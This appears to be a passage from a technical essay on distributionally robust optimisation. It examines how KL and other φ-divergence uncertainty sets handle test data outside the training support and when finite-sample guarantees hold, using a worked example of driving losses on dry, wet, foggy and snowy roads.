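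However, m and B come from outside the KL set. The modeller cannot determine m from the training data and has to estimate it from test inputs or assume it, and many losses have no natural B. If 0.1% of test drives are snowy, the actual test loss passes the 2.68 limit once the loss on a snowy drive exceeds about 790, and the ceiling of 4 once it exceeds about 2,100. Losses this large are plausible if the loss on an ordinary drive represents a delay and the loss on a snowy one represents a crash. Rare events with very large losses are also a common reason for using DRO.

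### When the model class is rigid

The comparison of two models assumed that losses on snow can vary freely while losses on the other roads stay fixed. For some model classes they cannot. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, such as stopping distance, as a straight-line function of road position, and the true relation is also a straight line without noise. The prediction error e is then a straight line too, so the errors on dry and foggy roads determine the error on snow:

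$$e(4)=2\,e(2)-e(0).$$

If the absolute error on every training road is at most ε, the absolute error on snow is at most 3ε, so the squared loss there is at most nine times the largest squared loss in training. A low KL worst case at a large radius is therefore now evidence that the loss on snow is tolerable.

The worst-case loss over the KL set, W(r), does not bound the test loss. If the largest training loss is 4, W(r) is at most 4, but the loss on snow can be 36. This ninefold difference comes from the geometry of straight lines and the positions of the roads, neither of which appears in the KL formula.

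The factor also rises steeply as the class becomes more flexible. Suppose the training data cover the whole interval from 0 to 2, and the error is a polynomial of known degree. By a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials, an error of at most ε on the interval limits the error at position 4 to 17ε for a quadratic and 99ε for a cubic. For degree 10 the limit is about 22.6 million times ε. A neural network with many parameters can fit the training interval closely and still take almost any value at position 4, so in general there is no useful limit of this kind on its error.

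The assumption must hold in the world as well as in the model. If stopping distance follows a straight line up to position 2 and bends upwards beyond it, a straight-line model can fit the training data perfectly and still be badly wrong on snow. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) relies on a different structural assumption, taken from a method called engression, that noise enters before the unknown function acts on the input. An outcome observed at the edge of the training range then partly reflects the function's value just beyond the edge, which makes some extrapolation possible. If the noise enters after the function has acted, the outcomes carry no information about the function beyond the edge.

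### When the supports overlap only on paper

Adding a little noise to every input seems an easy way out. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so after adding it no test distribution lies outside the training support, and on the roads every divergence becomes finite. How large it becomes depends on the noise. For two Gaussians with means a and b and the same standard deviation σ,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

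If two normal distributions have means 1 apart and the same standard deviation of 0.01, the KL divergence between them is 5,000. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 50. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that decision rules learned from a fixed log of past actions can have an arbitrarily large divergence even when they stay within the support of those actions.

At ordinary radii, the noise hardly changes what the set contains. Within radius 3 of the training Gaussian, the mean can move by at most 0.01·√6, or about 0.024, but the test mean is a full unit away. The point halfway to the test mean is 50 standard deviations out, and the training Gaussian gives values beyond it a total probability of about e^(−1,255). By the inequality from the start of this section, no distribution within radius 3 can put more than 0.3% of its mass there.

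A radius of 5,000 does admit the test distribution, along with a great deal else:

- It admits the training distribution restricted to any event with a probability of at least e^(−5,000), which is about 10^(−2,171).
- The mean can move by a full unit in either direction and, if the data have many dimensions, in any direction at all.
- Since KL is convex, the set also contains a mixture that keeps 99% of the training distribution and puts the other 1% around a point 10 units away, at a distance of 1,000 standard deviations.

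With a million training samples, each blurred by the same noise, putting all the mass on the worst sample uses only log(1,000,000), or 13.8, of the radius of 5,000. The rest is enough to move that mass almost a full unit towards wherever the loss is highest. The frequencies in the training data then have almost no effect, and the problem is close to robust optimisation over a neighbourhood of the samples. The modeller cannot choose a radius that both covers the shift and keeps the training probabilities relevant.

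Near-disjoint supports cause most, but not all, of the same problems as disjoint ones. Suppose snow has a training probability of one in a million and the radius is still 0.205. If the loss on snow is 10, the worst-case loss stays at 2.68. If the loss on snow is 1,000, the worst-case loss rises to about 24.5, because the worst-case distribution now gives snow about 2.3% of its mass. Even a very small training probability can therefore be enough for an extreme loss to affect the objective. With a training probability of e^(−5,000), however, the worst-case loss would be 2.68 in both cases, despite the overlap.

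Other researchers have found the same limit in different settings. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) counts a point as lacking sufficient support if its training density is below a small threshold and no higher than its test density, so zero density is the extreme case. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), estimates based on KL sets can converge arbitrarily slowly unless the smallest positive probability is bounded away from zero.

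For a finite list of outcomes, the usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a little probability to every outcome on the list. With 1,000 recorded drives and one imaginary drive added per road type, snow gets a probability of 1/1,004, and the divergence of the all-snow distribution falls to 6.9. This works only if snow was already on the list. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) uses smoothing to obtain a guarantee for finite samples, but the guarantee includes a term that stays above zero however large the sample grows, because smoothing pulls the estimate towards the uniform distribution.

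KL sets are too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. In the road example, a large enough radius admits a distribution that is all fog, but no finite radius admits one with any snow. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, with a classification loss, assuming the test distribution is close to the training distribution in KL or a similar divergence brings no benefit, and suggests that the set is in a sense too wide. Subramanyam and colleagues note that KL sets can leave out the true distribution and still include pathological ones.

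### What a promise about unseen data requires

No method can guarantee anything about data it has never seen, and a defender of KL sets could argue that this makes the criticism unfair. To see why no such guarantee is possible, suppose two worlds share the same training distribution, which contains no snow, but the model's loss on snow is 10 in one and 1,000 in the other. Any procedure that uses only the training data returns the same upper limit on the loss in both worlds, so a limit that is valid in both must be at least 1,000. The same argument works with any figure in place of 1,000, so no finite limit is always valid.

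A guarantee therefore needs an added assumption that rules out some of these worlds. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) likewise calls the problem of test data beyond the training support ill-posed without assumptions that connect the test data to the training data. The paper assumes that the change from training to test is in some sense minimal. When the shift affects the whole observation, its method can recover the unchanged content only if the shift is moderate, but when the shift affects only a small part, its size does not matter. Chen and Xia instead pair each test input with nearby training inputs and assume that the model's output and the loss cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Wasserstein sets rest on a related assumption about distance and smoothness. Any of these assumptions may be false, but a modeller can state them, argue about them and sometimes check them.

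A KL set cannot encode such an assumption, because its worst-case loss depends only on the radius and the distribution of the losses under P. It cannot represent, for example, that snow resembles fog more than it resembles a dry road, or that the loss on snow is at most three times the loss on fog. Replacing snow with floods or an unpaved track would not change the worst-case loss over any KL set around P.

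A KL set can include demand levels missing from the record only if its centre gives them some probability. Brenner and Amin fit a density model to the record and use it as the centre, which gives these levels some probability. With 16 periods of data and the same upward shift in demand, the median cost above the optimum was 647% with the record as centre, 229% with a Gaussian model fitted to raw demand, and 52% with a log-normal model. The data and the type of set were the same in all three cases, so the large differences come from the centres' different upper tails.

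Building the set around a fitted model does not settle how large the radius should be. The set contains the test distribution only if the radius is at least the test distribution's divergence from the model, and Brenner and Amin point out that this divergence cannot be determined from the record. They choose the radius by experiment and give up the finite-sample guarantee. Some of their models also map every draw back into the range of recorded values, so the required radius is infinite if test demand can exceed the recorded maximum.

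## Divergences that allow mass on unseen points

Brenner and Amin allowed for unrecorded demand by moving the centre of the KL set. A modeller can instead keep the training distribution as the centre and replace KL with another divergence from the same family, the φ-divergences. Several of these stay finite when a test distribution puts some mass on points that never occur in training.

### The growth constant

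Each φ-divergence is defined by a convex function φ on the non-negative numbers with φ(1) = 0. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, the divergence of Q from P is the average of φ(dQ/dP) under P. Setting φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives KL.

This average leaves out any mass that Q puts where P has none. To find what such mass should cost, give an unseen point a tiny training probability p and a test probability q. The point contributes p·φ(q/p), which equals q times φ(t)/t at t = q/p. As p shrinks to zero, t grows without limit and the contribution tends to q·g, where

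$$g=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\varphi(t)}{t}.$$

This limit is the growth constant, the price per unit of mass outside the training support. By Lebesgue's decomposition, any Q has an absolutely continuous part, with density ratio h, and a singular part, with mass m. The general φ-divergence is

$$D_\varphi(Q,P)=\mathbb E_P[\varphi(h)]+g\,m.$$

For KL, φ(t)/t grows like log t, so its limit g is infinite and any positive mass m on unseen points makes the divergence infinite. Reversed KL has φ(t) = −log t + t − 1, which gives g = 1. If the test distribution puts a tenth of its mass on snow, which is absent from the training data, the density ratio h is 0.9 on every road in the training data. Those roads contribute φ(0.9), or about 0.005, and the snow adds 0.1·1, so the divergence is about 0.105.

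Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It has φ(t) = ½|t − 1| and g = ½. If a tenth of the test data is snow, the roads in the training data contribute 0.05 and the snow contributes g × 0.1 = 0.05, so the total variation is 0.1.

Adding a multiple of t − 1 to φ changes g but not the divergence between any two probability distributions. For example, −log t also generates reversed KL, with g = 0. But adding such a multiple never makes a finite g infinite.

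### Which points can appear and which can vanish

Conversely, φ(0) determines whether a point in the training data can lose all its probability. A point with training probability p and test probability zero contributes p·φ(0) to the divergence, so this can happen only if φ(0) is finite.

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, classify divergences by these two limits. They say a divergence can "pop" a scenario if it allows the scenario's probability to rise from zero, and "suppress" one if it allows the probability to fall to zero. The table applies their classification to five common divergences.

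| Divergence | φ(t) | g | φ(0) | Can pop unseen points | Can suppress seen points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | ∞ | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reversed KL | −log t + t − 1 | 1 | ∞ | Yes | No |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ | Yes | Yes |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | ∞ | 1 | No | Yes |
| Neyman chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | ∞ | Yes | No |

(Love and Bayraksan call Neyman's version the "χ²-distance" and Pearson's the "modified χ²-distance". Their variation distance is twice the total variation.)

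Reversing the arguments of a divergence swaps the two properties, as the KL and chi-squared rows show. A symmetric divergence therefore has both properties or neither. Total variation has both, and the J-divergence, which is the sum of KL and reversed KL, has neither.

Reversed KL is also called likelihood divergence, which helps explain its row. Suppose the training data are ten drives, five dry, three wet and two foggy. The likelihood of a distribution is the probability it assigns to this record, and a reversed-KL set of radius r contains every distribution whose likelihood is at least exp(−10r) times the highest possible. Scaling the observed frequencies by 0.9 and putting the remaining tenth of the mass on snow lowers the likelihood only by a factor of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. The record contains foggy drives, so a distribution without fog has likelihood zero and no set of finite radius includes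 it. Kuhn and colleagues also describe several statistical optimality properties of these sets, but those properties concern sampling error.

In the Cressie-Read family of divergences, indexed by a number β, KL lies on the boundary between those that allow mass on unseen points and those that don't. The family contains reversed KL in the limit β = 0, KL in the limit β = 1 and a multiple of Pearson chi-squared at β = 2. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the growth constant is 1/(1 − β) for β between 0 and 1 and infinite for β above 1. At β = 0.99 the constant is 100, and a distribution in a set of radius 0.1 can put up to about 0.1% of its mass on unseen points, but at β = 1 it can put none there.

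An approximation to KL can accidentally allow mass on unseen points, which an exact KL set never does. In *Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures*, Caunhye and Alem replace φ with piecewise linear functions, which are easier for solvers when some decisions must be whole numbers. The last piece has a finite slope, so the growth constant is finite even when the function approximates KL closely. Love and Bayraksan warn of a similar effect in code. Exponentials overflow in double precision once the exponent reaches about 710, so a programmer may cap the exponent. If the list of scenarios includes one with zero training probability, the cap can give it positive probability.

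### When absolute continuity is an added rule

Of the five divergences in the table, only KL and Pearson chi-squared require the test distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution. People often state that every φ-divergence requires this, probably in part because many definitions cover only absolutely continuous pairs. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) defines the φ-divergence this way. The restriction does no harm in an analysis of small reweightings, but a reader could mistake it for a property of the whole family. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) instead includes the growth constant in its definition.

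Many papers also impose absolute continuity deliberately. Kuhn and colleagues call a set "restricted" if it contains only the distributions within the radius that are absolutely continuous with respect to the centre. They trace these sets to the 2013 work of Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, who assumed a discrete centre. The restriction then allows only reweightings of the centre's points, so the inner problem becomes a finite convex programme. Shapiro later extended the theory to general centres.

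The restricted and unrestricted sets are identical for KL and Pearson chi-squared but differ for total variation. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses the restricted version of the total variation set. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "total variation set" alone whether a method covers unseen points.

Suppose a model never fails under the training distribution, and the total variation radius is 0.05. The worst-case failure rate is 0 over the restricted set, because every distribution in it gives failures zero probability, but 5% over the unrestricted set, provided that the model fails on at least one possible point.

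### The largest loss over the whole space

Kuhn and colleagues prove a duality formula that covers all these divergences. If the radius is positive, φ is continuous at 1 and the mean training loss is not minus infinity, the worst-case loss over the unrestricted set is

$$\inf_{\lambda_0\in\mathbb R,\ \lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda_0+\lambda r+\mathbb E_P\Big[\lambda\,\varphi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_0+\lambda g\ \ge\ \sup_{z}\ell(z).$$

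Here φ* is the convex conjugate of φ, the largest value of st − φ(t) over t, as a function of s. The multiplier λ is the price of divergence, as in the KL formula, and λ₀ is the price of probability, which must sum to 1. (At λ = 0, the formula uses the limiting value of the expression inside the average.)

Moving one unit of mass to an unseen point z adds ℓ(z) to the mean loss and λ₀ + λg to the penalty. The constraint requires the added penalty to be at least as large as the added loss. If it were smaller at some z, the multipliers λ₀ and λ would not give an upper bound, because adding more mass there would always increase the loss by more than the penalty. The supremum is over every possible point, including those with zero training probability.

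For KL, g is infinite, so the constraint always holds. The conjugate is exp(s) − 1, and minimising over λ₀ recovers Hu and Hong's formula. If the set is restricted and g is finite, the constraint need only hold for the essential supremum of the loss under P.

If g is finite and the loss has no upper limit over the whole space, no finite prices satisfy the constraint, and the worst-case loss is infinite. One can see this without duality. Let Q keep a share 1 − ε of the training distribution and put the remaining ε on one unseen point. Its divergence from P is

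$$\varphi(1-\varepsilon)+g\,\varepsilon,$$

which tends to zero with ε and does not depend on the point. For any positive radius, some fixed ε therefore fits, and the modeller can hold it constant while moving the point to places with higher and higher losses. The mean loss then grows without limit.

The popular claim about an infinite objective is correct here, because allowing for support shift makes the objective infinite when g is finite and the loss is unbounded outside the training support. The choice of uncertainty set and loss is still the cause, since the objective is infinite even if the test distribution equals the training distribution.

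A Gaussian loss has light tails and a finite worst case under KL, but its worst case under reversed KL or total variation is infinite at every positive radius. This holds even for the restricted sets, because the loss has an infinite essential supremum. Switching away from KL to cover unseen points may therefore turn a finite objective into an infinite one.

### The roads at radius 0.1

On the four roads the largest loss is 10, so every worst-case value is finite. Total variation is the simplest case. A set of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the mass to move anywhere, and the most harmful move is from dry roads, with a loss of 1, to snowy ones, with a loss of 10. This raises the mean loss by 0.1·9, from 1.9 to 2.8. In the restricted set the most harmful move is to foggy roads, which raises the mean loss by only 0.1·3, to 2.2.

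Kuhn and colleagues give the general formula for a bounded space:

$$W_{\mathrm{TV}}(r)=r\,\sup_z\ell(z)+(1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\ell).$$

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) here means the average of the highest losses covering a share 1 − r of the training probability. Removing a tenth of the training probability, all of it from dry roads, leaves the worst 90%, which has a mean loss of 2.0. The robust loss is again 0.1·10 + 0.9·2.0 = 2.8. The restricted version replaces the supremum, 10, with the essential supremum, 4, and gives 0.1·4 + 0.9·2.0 = 2.2.

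For reversed KL, the most snow that fits comes from scaling all other roads down by the same factor. If snow has mass m, the divergence is then −log(1 − m), so m can be at most 1 − exp(−r), or about 9.5% at radius 0.1. That distribution has a mean loss of 2.67, which is not quite the worst. The maximiser uses slightly less snow and moves some mass from dry roads to foggy ones. Writing L for the largest loss over the whole space, it gives each road in the training data a probability proportional to p/(L − ℓ), and the worst-case loss is

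$$W(r)=L-e^{-r}\exp\big(\mathbb E_P[\log(L-\ell)]\big).$$

The gaps L − ℓ are 9, 8 and 6, and their geometric mean under P is about 8.01. At radius 0.1 the worst-case loss is 10 − 0.905·8.01, or about 2.75. The worst-case distribution assigns probabilities of about 0.40 to dry roads, 0.27 to wet, 0.24 to foggy and 0.08 to snowy.

The formula holds only above a radius of about 0.012. Below that radius, the worst-case distribution puts no mass on snow, because a small shift from dry roads to fog raises the mean loss more for the same divergence. A finite growth constant allows mass on unseen points but does not guarantee that the worst-case distribution will place any there.

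| Set at radius 0.1 | Most snow allowed | Worst case, snow costs 10 | Worst case, snow costs 1,000 | Worst case, restricted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 0 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Reversed KL | 9.5% | 2.75 | 96.9 | 2.47 |
| Neyman chi-squared | 9.1% | 2.68 | 92.6 | 2.31 |
| Total variation | 10% | 2.80 | 101.8 | 2.20 |

A radius of 0.1 means something different for each divergence, so only comparisons within a row are informative. In the last three rows, the value depends strongly on the loss on snow, so these sets distinguish between the two models of the previous section, which differed only in that loss. Under unrestricted total variation, the safer model ranks higher even when the other is slightly better on fog.

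The bound also covers some support shifts. The test distribution that gives snow a probability of 0.1 lies on the boundary of the total variation set. If the loss on snow is 1,000, the mean loss under this distribution is 101.71, just below the worst-case value of 101.8. The reversed-KL set of radius 0.1 excludes this distribution, because including it requires a radius of at least 0.105.

Love and Bayraksan observed the same behaviour in a small electricity-generation problem with six scenarios. They left the most expensive scenario out of the data and gave each of the other five one observation. With reversed KL and a radius of r = 1.107, the worst-case distribution assigned the unobserved scenario a probability of about 63%. The maximum possible at that radius is 1 − exp(−r), or 67%. They took the radius from an asymptotic 95% confidence region, which is unreliable with only five observations.

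### The list of possible points

The missing scenario could receive probability because Love and Bayraksan had listed it and knew its loss. Every unrestricted set depends on such a list, or on a description of the whole space of points. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the worst-case value depends on this space as well as on the training distribution. If the modeller adds flooded roads, with a loss of 50, to the list of four roads, the worst-case value under total variation at radius 0.1 rises from 2.8 to 6.8, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

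Love and Bayraksan recommend a divergence that cannot pop scenarios when the data come only from observation and the modeller has little theoretical understanding of the problem. They find popping attractive when experts can add scenarios of interest to the observed ones. This is sensible advice about where extra scenarios can come from, but a modeller who follows the first recommendation has no protection against support shift.

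A special case in their paper shows how little the divergence itself adds. It has φ(t) = 0 for t at or above 1 − b and infinity below that, where b is between 0 and 1. The resulting set contains every distribution that keeps at least a share 1 − b of the training probability at each point, and its worst-case loss is

$$(1-b)\,\mathbb E_P[\ell]+b\,\sup_z\ell(z).$$

On the roads with b = 0.1, this is 0.9·1.9 + 0.1·10 = 2.71, and the worst-case distribution is the one with 10% snow. The modeller has supplied the share of unseen mass, b, and the largest loss, the same two inputs used to patch the KL bound by hand in the previous section.

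In supervised learning, the largest loss may also be a poor measure of the model. Each data point pairs an input with its correct label, which the modeller often does not know for an unseen input. If the space includes every input with every label, each classifier is wrong on some point, so the largest zero-one loss is always 1. Over a total variation ball of radius r, a model with training failure rate f then has a worst-case failure rate of f + r, capped at 1. Below that cap, DRO ranks models exactly as ordinary training does. To get a more informative value, the modeller would need to know which labels are possible on snow.

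An unrestricted set is also harder to compute with. The KL formula uses only averages over training samples, whereas an unrestricted set requires the largest loss over the whole space for each candidate model. Finding that loss is trivial for a short list of roads, but it is a hard search problem in itself for a neural network with images as inputs.

### Disjoint distributions all look the same

The examples so far put a modest amount of mass on unseen points. The main test distribution, which is all snow, shows a limit that applies to every φ-divergence.

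Because φ is convex, φ(t) is at most φ(0) + g·t. Averaging this inequality over the training distribution and adding the cost of the singular part gives

$$D_\varphi(Q,P)\ \le\ \varphi(0)+g(1-m)+g\,m\ =\ \varphi(0)+g.$$

If Q and P are mutually singular, then h is zero with probability 1 under P and m is 1, so the divergence equals φ(0) + g. For any given φ, all mutually singular pairs therefore have the same divergence, which is the largest possible. This result is part of Vajda's "range of values theorem", which *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) recovers using its method.

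A set that contains one fully disjoint test distribution must therefore have a radius of at least φ(0) + g, and a set of that radius contains every distribution. For total variation, this radius is 1. The worst-case loss on the roads is then 10, the training probabilities have no influence, and DRO becomes worst-case optimisation over all points.

For the other four divergences in the table, φ(0) + g is infinite, so no finite radius admits the all-snow distribution. KL and Pearson chi-squared exclude it because it contains snow, which is absent from the training data, while reversed KL and Neyman chi-squared exclude it because it lacks dry, wet and foggy roads. Reversed KL and Neyman chi-squared also exclude the all-fog distribution, because it lacks dry and wet roads, but a KL set admits it from radius 1.61.

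At radius 3, the worst-case distribution under reversed KL is about 95% snow, which is close to the all-snow distribution. Its mean loss is 9.60, whereas the worst-case mean loss under KL never exceeds 4. But the reversed KL result is almost what plain worst-case optimisation gives. Total variation behaves similarly below its critical radius. At radius 0.9, the set contains every distribution that shares at least a tenth of its mass with the training distribution, wherever the rest lies, and the worst-case loss is 9.4.

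A smaller radius avoids this collapse but still treats all unseen points alike. Suppose the list of roads also includes sleet, at position 2.1 with a loss of 4.2, and floods, at position 50 with a loss of 1,000. Sleet is close to fog and is plausibly the next condition a driver will meet. Moving a tenth of the mass to sleet, while keeping the other proportions, gives a total variation of 0.1 and a reversed KL of 0.105. Moving it to floods gives the same values, so any radius that allows the move to sleet also allows the move to floods.

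As Kuhn and colleagues put it, the divergence depends on how much mass leaves the training support and not on where it goes. The worst case then puts all of that mass on the point with the highest loss. Love and Bayraksan prove the corresponding result for a finite list of scenarios, where only a scenario with the highest loss can go from zero to positive probability. In the example, the total variation value at radius 0.1 is 101.8 because of the floods, and raising the loss on sleet from 4.2 to 900 would not change it.

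Every φ-divergence uses only the probabilities of the points, so it does not depend on where they lie. For example, swapping the positions of sleet and floods on the line leaves those probabilities, and therefore every φ-divergence, unchanged.

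## Why a set around a finite sample can miss the distribution behind it

So far, each uncertainty set has been centred on the training distribution P, as if the modeller knew it. In practice, the modeller has only N samples from P and centres the set on their empirical distribution, P_N. This can put P outside the set even if the test data also come from P.

### Excluded at every sample size

Suppose a driving model receives the road temperature as a continuous reading instead of one of four road types. The set of N recorded temperatures has probability zero under P and probability 1 under P_N, so the two distributions are mutually singular and no KL set of finite radius around P_N contains P. Adding a million readings does not help, because any finite set of exact values still has probability zero under P.

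*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* also concludes that the KL set excludes P. This holds for either order of the divergence's arguments, but the paper's reason applies only to reversed KL. It argues that every member of the set must give positive probability to each sample. In the usual order, members can give some samples zero probability, but they cannot place probability anywhere outside the sample.

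Other φ-divergences have the same problem. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out that a set around the sample contains either no continuous distribution or every distribution, because every continuous distribution is mutually singular with the empirical distribution and so has the largest possible divergence from it.

Instruments round their readings, so real data take values from a finite list. A KL set around the sample can then contain P, but only if the sample includes every value that P can produce. Three sensors with 1,000 levels each have a billion possible combinations, and a million samples cover at most a thousandth of them. When the list is short, a larger sample is more likely to include every value. In the road example, the probability of seeing no fog is about 11% in ten drives and about 0.1% in thirty.

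### A valid bound without the true distribution

The standard argument for a data-driven set is that the modeller can choose the radius so that the set contains P with, say, 95% probability. If the set contains P, the worst-case loss is at least the true mean loss for every model simultaneously. Wasserstein sets can achieve this coverage for continuous data, though the required radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions as the sample grows. A KL set around the sample has zero probability of containing a continuous P, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

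But the bound holds as long as some distribution in the set has a mean loss at least as high as P's, even if P itself is not in the set. If the sample losses average 1.8 and the true mean is 1.9, shifting a little weight towards the higher losses raises the average to 1.9, though the reweighted sample is still singular to P.

Empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988, determines how much reweighting this takes. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N be the sample losses and μ the true mean loss. Give the samples weights w₁, …, w_N that sum to 1, and find the smallest reversed KL at which the weighted mean equals μ:

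$$R_N=\min_{w}\Big\{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log(Nw_i)\;:\;\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\ell_i=\mu\Big\}.$$

If the sample points are independent and the loss has a finite, non-zero variance, then for large N the quantity 2N·R_N approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has 95% of its mass below 3.84. At a radius of 3.84/(2N), or 1.92/N, the range of mean losses over the set therefore contains μ for about 95% of samples of size N.

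Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, builds a DRO method on this result. The set contains only reweightings of the samples, and Lam stresses that it has a low or even zero probability of containing P. In one experiment, a newsvendor orders 30 units and demand follows a continuous exponential distribution with mean 20. Over 1,000 repetitions, the set never contained the true demand distribution, but the range of mean losses over the set contained the true mean loss 91.9% of the time with 20 samples and 94.4% with 80.

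The chi-squared distribution has one degree of freedom because the method estimates only one number, the mean loss. A set that must contain a whole distribution on k outcomes needs a chi-squared quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes the set much larger. Lam tried this larger radius on 30 samples of demand rounded to k values. The range then contained the true mean 99.6% of the time for k = 5 and every time for k = 10 or more, so the set was larger than a 95% guarantee required. With the smaller radius, it contained the true mean 94% to 96% of the time.

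### The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend the result to every φ-divergence whose φ is smooth near 1. This includes both orders of KL but not total variation, whose φ has a kink there. For either order of KL at radius ρ/(2N), they show that the worst-case loss over reweightings of the samples is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i\;+\;s_N\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;+\;\text{an error that shrinks faster than } \frac{1}{\sqrt N},$$

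where s_N is the standard deviation of the sample losses. This is the Gaussian expression m + s√(2r) with r = ρ/(2N), but the loss no longer has to be Gaussian, because the radius is so small. With ρ = 2.71, the multiplier √ρ is 1.645, and the worst-case loss is approximately the textbook one-sided 95% confidence limit for a mean.

If 100 recorded drives have exactly the training proportions, the mean loss is 1.9 and the standard deviation is about 1.14. The radius is 2.71/200, or about 0.0135, and the worst-case loss is 2.09. The textbook formula gives 1.9 + 1.645·1.14/10, which is also 2.09.

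The confidence limit can be valid for large N even when the loss is heavy-tailed. For example, a Pareto loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has finite variance, so the limit applies. Yet a KL set around P would have an infinite worst-case expected loss at every positive radius. The small set around the sample avoids this because its distributions put weight only on the N sampled losses and its radius shrinks as N grows.

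Duchi and colleagues describe the extra term as a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. It favours models whose losses vary little across data points. A modeller could add the standard deviation to the objective directly, but that term is generally not convex in the model's parameters, even when the loss is. The worst-case loss is convex whenever the loss is, so DRO gives almost the same penalty in a form that standard solvers can handle.

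### Conditions on the losses

For a model fixed in advance, independent samples and a finite, non-zero variance are enough for the bound to hold. But a modeller who picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss uses the samples to choose it, so a bound that holds for each model separately may fail for the chosen one. One remedy is to require the bound to hold for all models at once.

Lam proves such a guarantee under two main conditions. First, the loss functions must form a Donsker class, which roughly means that the errors of the sample means, multiplied by √N, behave like a Gaussian process across all models together. This holds if the parameters lie in a bounded set and a small change in them changes the loss on a data point by at most M times the size of that change, where M may depend on the data point but must have a finite mean square. Second, the average distance of the loss from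 its mean must stay above the same positive level for all models.

The radius also has to grow to cover many decisions at once. Lam tested 20 order quantities together with continuous demand. The radius for a single decision gave ranges that contained all 20 true means only 82.4% of the time with 20 samples and 85.1% with 80. A larger radius that accounts for how the losses of different orders vary together raised these figures to 92.8% and 95.3%.

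Duchi and colleagues bound a different quantity, the lowest true mean loss that any model can achieve. They assume a compact parameter set, the same bound on how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and a finite second moment. If the best model is also unique, the coverage given by the single-decision radius converges to the intended level as N grows. If several models tie for best, the upper limit can have lower coverage.

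Coverage also depends on whether the samples are independent. Bad weather comes in runs, so consecutive drives resemble each other, and a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent ones. Duchi and colleagues show that for data from a Markov chain, coverage depends on how much the correlation inflates the variance of the sample mean. If the correlation doubles that variance, an interval designed for 95% coverage has only about 83%.

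### The least cautious bound on a finite list

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) look for the best possible bound when the list of outcomes is finite. They consider every rule whose predicted loss is a continuous function of P_N, whether or not the rule uses an uncertainty set. A rule disappoints if the true mean loss exceeds its prediction. The sample mean typically disappoints about half the time, however large the sample. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as exp(−rN) for every possible P, and look for the rule that gives the lowest predictions while meeting this requirement.

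The best rule is the worst-case loss over all Q with KL(P_N‖Q) ≤ r, which is a reversed-KL set. (The paper calls the usual order "reverse", so its labels are the opposite of those used here.)

The proof uses Sanov's theorem. If Q generates the data, the probability that the sample frequencies are close to P′ is roughly exp(−N·KL(P′‖Q)). Suppose that, for a sample with frequencies P′, a rule predicts less than the mean loss under some Q with KL(P′‖Q) < r. If Q is the true distribution, the rule underestimates the mean loss on samples close to P′, and the probability of such samples falls more slowly than exp(−rN). The prediction must therefore be at least as high as the mean loss under every such Q.

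Conversely, the expected loss under P can exceed the worst-case loss over the reversed-KL set only if the set excludes P. With d possible outcomes, the probability of that exclusion is at most (N+1)^d·exp(−rN). For the four roads and r = 0.1, this bound falls below 5% at about 250 drives.

The radius here stays fixed as N grows, and distributions in the set can give probability to any outcome on the list, including those absent from the sample. The second property is essential, because Liu and colleagues prove that a rule whose prediction never exceeds the largest observed loss cannot achieve any positive rate for all P. Suppose that 99% of drives are foggy and 1% snowy, so the true mean loss is 4.06. A sample of 100 drives has about a 37% chance of containing no snow, in which case the rule predicts at most 4, which is below the true mean. This chance falls as the sample grows, but it can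 fall arbitrarily slowly if snow is rare enough.

This result applies to KL sets in the usual order at every radius, and to the reweighting sets of Lam and of Duchi and colleagues. It does not contradict their guarantees, which hold as N grows with P and the error probability (5%, for example) fixed. The exponential requirement is also stricter than some modellers need, because a shortfall of 0.06 counts the same as one of 600.

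### A continuous loss that defeats the bound

According to Liu and colleagues, the exponential guarantee for reversed KL extends to continuous data on a bounded range if the loss is continuous, but only for each decision separately. They show that the guarantee does not hold for the decision that minimises the worst-case loss, a question Van Parys and colleagues had left open.

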